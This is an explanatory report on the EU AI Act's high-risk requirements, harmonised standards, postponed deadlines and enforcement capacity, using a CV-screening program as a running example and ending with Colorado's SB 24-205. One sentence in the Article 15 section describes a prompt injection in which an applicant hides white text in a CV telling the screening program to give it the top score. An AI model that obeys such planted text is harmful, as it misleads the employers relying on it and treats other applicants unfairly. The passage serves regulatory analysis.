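**Risk management (Article 9).** The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must repeat this throughout the system's life. Article 9 sets no limit on the remaining risk, but it requires the company to test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand. Unlike the NIST framework, it doesn't let the company wait for the results before choosing those thresholds. The company still chooses them itself. For example, it might allow the system to wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, but it could also choose 20%.

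**Data (Article 10).** The data used to train and test the program must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, though the Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". The company must record where the data came from and how it prepared them. It must also examine them for bias, since a program trained on ten years of decisions by recruiters who favoured young men may have learned the same preference. To check for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally protects. The amended Act lets it use such data if no other data would do, provided it restricts access and deletes the data afterwards.

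Article 11 requires the company to compile technical documentation showing that the program complies with the Act. It covers the program's design, data, test methods and signed test reports, and must include the program's accuracy for the specific groups of people it will be used on. The company must keep the documentation for ten years. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up.

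**Logging (Article 12).** The program must automatically record events while it runs, and a related article requires the company to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An investigator could then reconstruct what happened to a particular application if the logs are detailed enough. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

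**Information for deployers (Article 13).** The company writes instructions that tell employers what the program is for, how accurate it is and when it may fail. It needs to include how well the program performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the instructions may omit a weakness recorded in the technical file.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must let a person understand the program's output, disregard it and stop the program. It should also help people avoid trusting the machine too readily. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The CV program has no such rule, and its design makes oversight difficult. A recruiter who sees only the top tenth of applicants can overrule a bad recommendation but won't see who was wrongly rejected. The company could fix this by also showing the recruiter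 a random sample of rejected CVs.

**Quality management (Article 17).** The company needs written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and record-keeping, and a list of who is responsible for each. The 2026 amendments allow smaller firms to scale these procedures to their size, as long as the procedures remain rigorous enough to ensure that the product complies. An inspector can check whether the procedures exist and whether staff follow them, but, as with a management certificate, these checks don't measure how often the program is wrong.

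### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The numbers in these articles concern records and staffing. Article 15 covers performance but sets no numbers. It requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The consistency requirement goes beyond average accuracy, but Article 15 does not say how to measure consistency, how many test cases are enough or how certain the provider must be of the result.

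The provider also chooses the metric. Suppose recruiters invite one applicant in ten to an interview, and the company defines accuracy as agreement with the recruiters. A program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. If the company instead measured accuracy by how well the people hired were doing a year later, the same program would have no score, because it would never have hired anyone. A more useful metric is the share of qualified applicants that the program rejects. The technical file must explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. If an inspector reads the file, this requirement gives them grounds to object to an unsuitable metric.

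Suppose the company picks the sensible metric and keeps its 5% limit. It runs the program on 400 applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, and the program passes because it wrongly rejects only 12 of them, or 3%. However, 60 of the 400 are over 50 years old, and the program wrongly rejects 6 of those, or 10%. With so few people, the true rate for older applicants could be from about 4% to 20%. The company has to record the group's result in its file, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether the gap is acceptable or require the company to test more older applicants to measure it better. Discrimination law may settle whether the gap is acceptable, but usually only after somebody has complained.

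No single figure could suit both a CV program and a lift door, and the legislators left the detail to others. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline and does not require providers to use the results. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance, could be more specific. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

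Specialists have found Article 15 hard to apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide from the aai-institute, notes that the Act does not clearly define those three terms. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider could truthfully answer yes to that question even if the system were right only 60% of the time.

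The only firm duty on accuracy is to disclose it. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. An employer comparing two CV-screening programs would have figures for both, but the vendors may have measured different things.

Article 15's cybersecurity rules also require the company to protect the CV program, in proportion to the risk, against inputs designed to cause mistakes. For example, an applicant can hide white text in a CV that tells the program to give it the top score. If the program relies on a language model, the company probably cannot block every such trick, for the practical reasons given in the previous section. It will have to decide how much protection is "appropriate", as it did for accuracy.

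### From self-assessment to the CE mark

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, do this through "internal control", which means that they assess themselves. The CV company goes through these steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
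2. It checks its own technical file against the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.
3. It confirms that the way it designed the program, and its plan for monitoring the program after sale, match the file.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim.
5. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software. Shoppers know this mark from toys and chargers.
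6. It registers itself and the program in the EU database.

The company may then sell the program, although nobody outside it has looked at the file. The CE mark on such a product means only that the provider declares it compliant. The database makes some outside scrutiny possible, because the entry for a high-risk system includes the declaration and the instructions for use, which contain the accuracy figures. A rejected applicant or a journalist could look them up. (Systems for law enforcement and migration are exempt from publishing their instructions.)

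VDE, a German technology association, explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The company can therefore retrain its program every month if its original file includes a plan for doing so. If it began selling the program as a tool for deciding whom to dismiss, it would need a new assessment.

Other systems may need a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. The dividing line is as follows:

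- **Biometric systems on the Annex III list.** The provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes that role.
- **Products on the Annex I list.** The provider follows the procedure in the law on that product. For most medical software this involves a notified body. Where product law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess itself, it may still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.
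- **All other uses on the Annex III list.** The provider assesses itself, with or without standards.

A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can inspect the training and test data, require further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. An examiner with these powers could have told the CV company to test its system on more applicants over 50.

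### The deployer's rights assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system will affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

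The duty to write an assessment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV program must write one, but a supermarket chain doesn't have to, even if it uses the same program on far more applicants. The supermarket must still follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Telling applicants partly addresses the problem, raised in the first section, that people rarely sue over a program they don't know about.

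On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. They may reuse parts of the impact assessment that privacy law already requires. The Commission is recruiting deployers to test the draft on their own systems, which should show whether busy officials can give useful answers.

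A deployer might borrow a way to grade its answers from a separate Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Without averaging, mild effects on other rights cannot hide a grave effect on one. But two assessors could easily disagree on whether a risk belongs in the second level or the third.

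### Fines and costs

A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The €15 million fine does not apply to breaches of Article 27, so penalties for skipping the rights assessment depend largely on national law.

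For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, except for banned practices. The rule protects small firms from ruinous fines but weakens the deterrent.

In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission originally estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. It expected human oversight to cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, which for a small firm would be far more than the other costs.

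Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a higher estimate to the Commission for certain high-risk systems: €23,850 to €40,400 each, nearly three times the 2021 total. Mills's figure is second-hand, and all of these numbers are forecasts. Real costs will not be known until companies have gone through the procedure.

Rough figures suggest that the fines give large firms a much stronger financial reason to comply than small ones. If the CV company has a turnover of €1 million, its largest possible fine is €30,000. Compliance that costs €14,500 is cheaper than risking that fine only if the chance of paying it is at least 48%, and compliance that costs €40,400 is more expensive than the fine itself. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €30 million, so a chance of about one in 700 is enough to justify even the higher compliance cost. The main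 threat to the small company is that an authority could order it to withdraw its only product.

### Too heavy or too weak?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an essay on a constitutional law blog, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. That seems too harsh for manufacturers. Machinery makers are now regulated under their own sector's law, and the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that the matching AI duties can be limited. The criticism better fits the CV company, which has gained sixteen months and the promise of a simpler form but must still satisfy all eight articles.

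Defenders of the Act can reply that a careful company would do what it requires anyway. A firm that sells hiring software without testing it on older applicants saves money but leaves those applicants to bear the harm from any errors. This reply is strong for the testing and data requirements but weaker for the paperwork, particularly when a firm has to build a quality management system from nothing.

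Other critics think the checks are too weak. In a joint opinion on the 2021 proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked that an outside body generally assess high-risk systems before sale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a similar complaint about the separate rules for frontier models. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

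The legislators argue in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but much less with the kinds of risk on the Annex III list, so outside assessment should start with a narrow scope. The Commission can later extend it to the other Annex III areas without a new law. The certifiers' inexperience is a fair reason to start gradually, because they could charge high fees and add little. But it leaves open who will catch a bad self-assessment in the meantime.

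Both complaints can be true, and the word "appropriate" contributes to both problems. A company that doesn't know what level of accuracy will satisfy an inspector may pay consultants to document everything, while a less scrupulous one can declare a poor result appropriate. A published test for CV programs, with a maximum rate of wrongly rejected applicants and a minimum number of people from each group, would make compliance cheaper to plan and false declarations easier to spot. People would first have to agree on the numbers, and any limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Without a set limit, nobody will read the CV company's file critically unless a national authority asks to see it.

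## Enforcing the EU AI Act: late standards, postponed deadlines and national authorities

The CV company does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It would have had to meet them from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The technical standards meant to explain the requirements were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities meant to enforce them.

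### How a request becomes a harmonised standard

Since 1985 the EU has usually regulated products in two layers. A law sets "essential requirements", such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works like this:

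1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC created theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they don't vote or write the text.
3. The draft goes out for a "public enquiry", during which anyone may comment on it.
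4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

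Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission noted in its 2025 request that this presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

Suppose a harmonised standard required makers of CV-screening software to test it on at least 1,000 qualified applicants, including 200 over 50, and to wrongly reject no more than 5% of either group. A company could run that test and file the result, and an inspector who doubted the software would have to find a fault in the test or other evidence against the software. Without a standard, the company would have to persuade the inspector that its own test, say of 400 applicants with only 60 over 50, was "appropriate". Even when a harmonised standard exists, providers may prove compliance in another way, but they then have to make the whole argument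 themselves.

Makers of biometric systems have even more at stake, because they can't assess themselves until harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission exist.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act entered into force more than a year later, so the experts began work on the standards while its wording could still change. The first deadline was April 2025.

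Two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service. Two months was unlikely to be enough to fix these faults, since a public enquiry and a vote still had to follow.

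On 30 September that year, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC took a first decision in support of JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in mid-October. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that won enough support at the public enquiry could skip the later vote. Skipping the vote saves months but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text.

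### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the standard still went through the later vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

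The standard describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires. In the draft that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers. The provider has to work out which rules apply to it and adopt a strategy for following them. Its managers set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. Further clauses cover:

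- staff competence and resources
- design, testing and data management
- suppliers and changes to the system
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents
- regular reviews and the correction of faults

The clause on suppliers could matter as much to the CV company as the one on testing. If its program relies on another firm's language model, the company needs a procedure for finding out when that firm changes the model and deciding whether to test again. The draft's annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights might also lead the company to talk to older job-seekers before it designs its tests.

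A provider that already has a quality management system under another law, such as a medical device maker, can add the new requirements to it instead of building a second one. The draft also takes account of a provider's size, which should lower the high set-up costs described in the previous section, although nobody knows by how much.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as one of the first building blocks and links it mainly to Article 17, so its claim that "this standard changes everything" is an exaggeration. Because EN 18286 applies to every sector, it can require a company to have a testing procedure but can't set a pass mark for CV-screening software. The company could follow it perfectly, gain the presumption of conformity with Article 17, and still sell a program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants over 50. Following the standard would not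 settle whether that program satisfies Article 15.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management published in 2023, was unsuitable for Article 17 because it differs from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Accepting it would have saved the committee a lot of work and let firms already certified under it reuse what they had.

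ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If the CV program rejects some qualified older applicants and they never find out, the risk to the company's objectives may be small, because no customer complains and nobody sues. Under the Act the risk is serious, because the harm to the applicants is the same whether or not the company suffers.

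An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still gives a company a head start on the paperwork. The standard also has clauses on assessing the impact of AI on people, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its own clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. But the company must fill the gaps, and the certificate creates no presumption of conformity.

### The standards still in draft

The other standards the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026. Each should help answer a question the Act leaves open for the CV company.

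| Subject | Article | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | When is a remaining risk acceptable? |
| Data | 10 | How many older applicants make the data "sufficiently representative"? |
| Logging | 12 | How much detail would let an investigator reconstruct a rejection? |
| Information for deployers | 13 | When must the instructions give results for separate groups? |
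| Human oversight | 14 | How can the company show that recruiters are able to catch errors? |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which metric, how many test cases and what conditions? |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which attacks, such as hidden text in a CV, should it test for? |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How should it check its own technical file? |

Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria make standards for AI hard to write. Standards for physical products can often meet them, since two laboratories that load the same lift cable with the same weight should get the same result. But two testers measuring how often a CV-screening program rejects qualified applicants first have to agree on who is qualified, and even experienced recruiters may disagree about that.

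The standards also have to cover systems as different as CV programs and lift doors, which can't share a pass mark. The committee could set separate limits for each use, but that would take many more standards and years of further work. It could instead write a general procedure for each provider to choose and justify its own limit, but that would leave much of the arbitrary choice in place. The second option seems more likely because the subjects on the list are all general. Providers would then still partly decide what "appropriate" means in Article 15, even after the standard is published.

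More specific standards may follow for products such as lifts and medical devices. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request documents that combine the AI requirements with those of each product law. These documents must build on the general standards, so they will come even later.

Risk management is also difficult because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, which have no agreed unit of measurement, as well as injuries, which engineers can count. If a change to the CV program halves wrongful rejections overall but slightly raises them among disabled applicants, no formula can determine whether the risk has gone down.

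Robustness tests try a list of disturbances, but a system can withstand all of them and still fail on a new one. In Humanity's First Exam, the Google test from the first section, changing the wording or layout of an easy question sometimes made a model get it wrong. A standard with a short, fixed list would be reproducible but easy to train for. Using a longer or changing list would provide better evidence, but two laboratories might get different results.

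Time is also short. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that speed, another draft would have to enter its public enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties on CV software now begin. Even then, providers would receive the standard on the day they needed to have finished applying it. Skipping the vote could save a few months.

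As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. It also said it might fill the gaps with guidance, which would help an honest provider decide what to do but wouldn't create a presumption.

### The new dates

The European Union dated its amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, 8 July 2026. Some accounts say that the EU adopted it on 29 May, but the European Parliament (2026) did not vote on the text until 16 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on CV software would have begun. The changes are as follows:

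- **Uses on the Annex III list, such as CV screening:** the duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- **Products on the Annex I list, such as lifts and medical devices:** they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

An earlier proposal would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. Companies have a date to plan for, but they could again face a deadline without finished standards, as they did in the summer of 2026. Under the law, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready "in due time".

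The amendments also clarify what happens to systems already on sale. If the CV company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid changing the design. A company that found its program was unfair to older applicants might hesitate to redesign it, because the redesigned program would have to meet all the requirements. The exemption should matter less for software that changes often, since a provider that keeps redesigning its product will soon lose the exemption.

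### Was the delay justified?

The legislators argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs unnecessarily. Without standards, the CV company would have had to interpret "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" itself. It might have spent €14,500, the Commission's upper estimate, and then had to repeat some of the work when the standards came out. In many countries, there would also have been no authority it could ask for advice. Companies would have interpreted the terms differently, and national authorities might have judged those interpretations inconsistently.

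The delay mainly harms people outside the industry. For another 16 months, employers can use CV-screening software that its provider has not tested against any threshold set in advance. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but they can invoke it only if they suspect discrimination.

Postponement also puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage, because they spent money to be ready by August 2026 and now compete against firms that waited. If providers come to expect another postponement, it will be rational for many to wait again. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, and many governments set up authorities late. The EU responded by moving the date for companies, which did little to hurry the standards bodies or the governments.

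The case for delay is much stronger for some duties than for others. A provider can hardly know what Article 15 demands without a standard on accuracy, but it doesn't need a standard to keep basic logs, let a recruiter overrule the program, or write down its error threshold before a test. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest. That would have been messier, since the requirements depend on one another and companies would have had to go through two rounds of compliance, but job applicants would have had some protection in the meantime.

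### Who will check

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities. Each country also needs a single point of contact for the Commission and the public. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 countries had notified the Commission of theirs, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's think tank. More may have done so since.

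Even a complete list of contact points would show little about capacity, because a country can name an office without hiring anyone able to examine an AI system. There appear to be no EU-wide figures on how many inspectors these authorities have. In Denmark, whose national standards body runs the secretariat of JTC 21, the government had still not appointed a national supervisor in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). This was already a practical problem because some of the Act's other rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, had just begun to apply.

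Staffing matters because the expected fine, as calculated in the first section, depends on the chance of being inspected. Suppose an authority has enough inspectors to examine one provider in a hundred each year and detects every violation at those providers. The CV company's largest possible fine is €30,000, so its expected fine for ignoring the Act is at most €300 a year, far less than the €14,500 cost of compliance. A few well-publicised orders to withdraw a product could do more to change behaviour, but authorities would need staff to investigate those cases too.

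The 2026 amendments move some supervision to the AI Office, part of the Commission. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its own models, the AI Office would normally be responsible for it. The CV company, which buys its language model from someone else, remains under national supervision. This division makes sense because a small national authority would struggle to investigate a frontier model. It also lets national authorities concentrate on smaller companies.

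### Too few assessors?

Notified bodies present a similar problem. They may assess AI systems only if a national authority has designated them under the Act for the relevant type of system. There seems to be no public count of designated bodies. The legislators said that one reason for the amendments was that assessment arrangements in member states were late.

To speed things up, the amendments let a testing organisation that already works under another product law, such as the one on medical devices, use a single application for that law and the AI Act where the product law provides for one. Organisations with an existing designation may also assess AI in their own type of product, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

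That temporary permission runs out in late January 2028, about six months before the duties on those products begin. A manufacturer that leaves its assessment until the spring of 2028 will therefore need a body with a full AI designation. If only a few bodies have one by then, queues will probably be long and fees high. Manufacturers can avoid this by applying early, but they need the standards to do that, and the standards may not be ready.

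### Enforcement so far

No authority can penalise a provider for failing the high-risk requirements, because those requirements don't apply yet. Enforcement starts with general-purpose models, which have separate rules. The Commission gained powers over their providers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

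Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright. The requests show that the Commission is using its new powers, but they are a normal first step and one of the mildest measures available. They do not establish that any company has broken a rule.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If each of the 30 or more companies submitted a long technical file, the unit would have about one person per file. Critics, including an ally of the Commission's president, have faulted the Commission over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The amending law directs the Commission to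 give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. If the Commission has trouble staffing enforcement despite its large budget, smaller member states will probably have more.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

If JTC 21 wrote a 5% limit on wrongful rejections into a standard, experts on a private committee would have decided how many qualified people an AI system may lawfully reject. Parliament would not have voted on that number.

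Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about this arrangement in July 2025. It relied on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor how standards bodies write them. The group argues that if standards are law, the public should know who drafts them. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients of any who are consultants, and the minutes and working documents. It also says a few large companies dominate the work.

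The public already has a right to see finished harmonised standards. In March 2024 the Court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing them, after the Commission had refused to give copies to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The judgment did not cover drafts or meetings, a gap that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

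The Commission replies that the standards have no legal effect until it cites them, which it can refuse to do, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. It adds that writing standards takes people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users. It also disputes that industry dominates. In a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent.

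That last figure is weaker than it looks because the Commission has no official data on whom the experts represent and relies on a survey by the committee's own task group. Head counts also don't measure influence, since an expert paid by an employer to work full-time on a draft can shape it far more than one who joins an occasional call. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, but these grants cover standards of every kind, and a large technology company could easily spend more on AI standards alone.

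However, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC's experts helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). These groups can argue their case, but outsiders can't tell how often they succeed.

Secrecy is harder to defend. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle and part of the code of conduct that experts hear about at the start of each meeting. The same code stops experts who repeat unminuted remarks from identifying the speaker or the speaker's employer without consent. The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This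 is a reasonable ground for protecting drafts, but publishing a list of participants and their employers would hardly reduce sales. Confidentiality may help experts speak frankly and compromise, but it also prevents the public from finding out, for example, whether a company that sells hiring software argued for a looser limit on wrongful rejections.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

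Greater openness would still leave a private committee making a political decision. Engineers are well placed to decide how to measure wrongful rejections and how many applicants a reliable test needs, but elected legislators, or the Commission under their supervision, could set the highest acceptable rate of wrongful rejections. The Commission could do this through its power to write common specifications, though it would have to defend an unpopular number in public. If the standards instead let each provider choose its own limit, the companies that sell the software will make the decision about applicants' rights in place of the committee.

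## Colorado's AI Act: repealed before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, SB 24-205. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services. Colorado repealed most of the law's duties in May 2026, before any company had to comply with them, whereas the EU postponed its similar duties.

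### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". This meant unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Reasonable care comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's place.

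Suppose a supermarket chain in Denver had used the CV-screening program from the previous sections, which wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants overall but 10% of those over 50. The vendor would have had to explain to the chain how it had tested the program and reduced discrimination before selling it. The chain would have had to:

- run a risk management programme and review it regularly
- write an impact assessment for the program, repeat it every year, and write another within 90 days of a substantial change
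- check at least once a year that the program was not causing discrimination
- notify the state attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that it was

If the chain did everything on the act's list, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise.

The impact assessment had to list "any metrics" the chain used to evaluate the program, but the act didn't set a metric or a pass mark. It also didn't state whether the chain had to finish the first assessment before it started using the program. A chain that recorded the 10% figure and kept using the program anyway would have had trouble claiming reasonable care. If it had measured only the overall 3%, the dispute would have been over whether a careful employer would have checked older applicants separately.

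No one would have routinely checked these documents. The attorney general could have demanded them, and the company would then have had up to 90 days to hand them over. The documents were exempt from the state's open records law, so journalists and rejected applicants could not have used it to get them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment under certain conditions, such as using the system only as its developer intended.

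### How the defence would have turned advice into law

If the attorney general had sued, the chain could have defended itself by proving that it had found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, an internal review or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It would also have had to prove that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework about as strict as the act. The same frameworks would have been one of the standards for judging whether the chain's risk management programme was reasonable.

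Under Colorado's Act, a company that followed neither the NIST framework nor an equivalent would have lost its best defence against a penalty and struggled to show that its programme was reasonable. Lawyers would have told their clients to follow the framework, and courts would probably have come to treat it as a description of what careful companies do, turning a voluntary text into a legal standard of care.

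As with the Texas safe harbour, a judge would have had to decide what counted as compliance. Suppose the chain had set its risk tolerance in advance at wrongful rejections of up to 15% in any age group. It could have argued that it followed the framework perfectly. If the judge had ruled that 15% was unreasonable, that ruling would have given the framework something like the pass mark that NIST declined to set, at least for hiring in Colorado.

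Like the Texas defence, the act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's text, so the revision the White House ordered would have let an administration hostile to the act rewrite one of its standards. Colorado's defence would also have worked only against the attorney general, not against an applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024, but in an accompanying letter he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it (Forman, Glasser and Shah, *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, 2024). He objected to its "complex compliance regime" and soon set up a working group to propose changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies complained that the act was too complex and burdensome. By December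 2024, the software industry's trade group had proposed its own edits in a marked-up copy of the act, which is still on the legislature's website (BSA, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024).

The duties were originally to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators considered several proposals to change the act, including *House Bill 25B-1008*, but agreed only to delay the start date to 30 June 2026.

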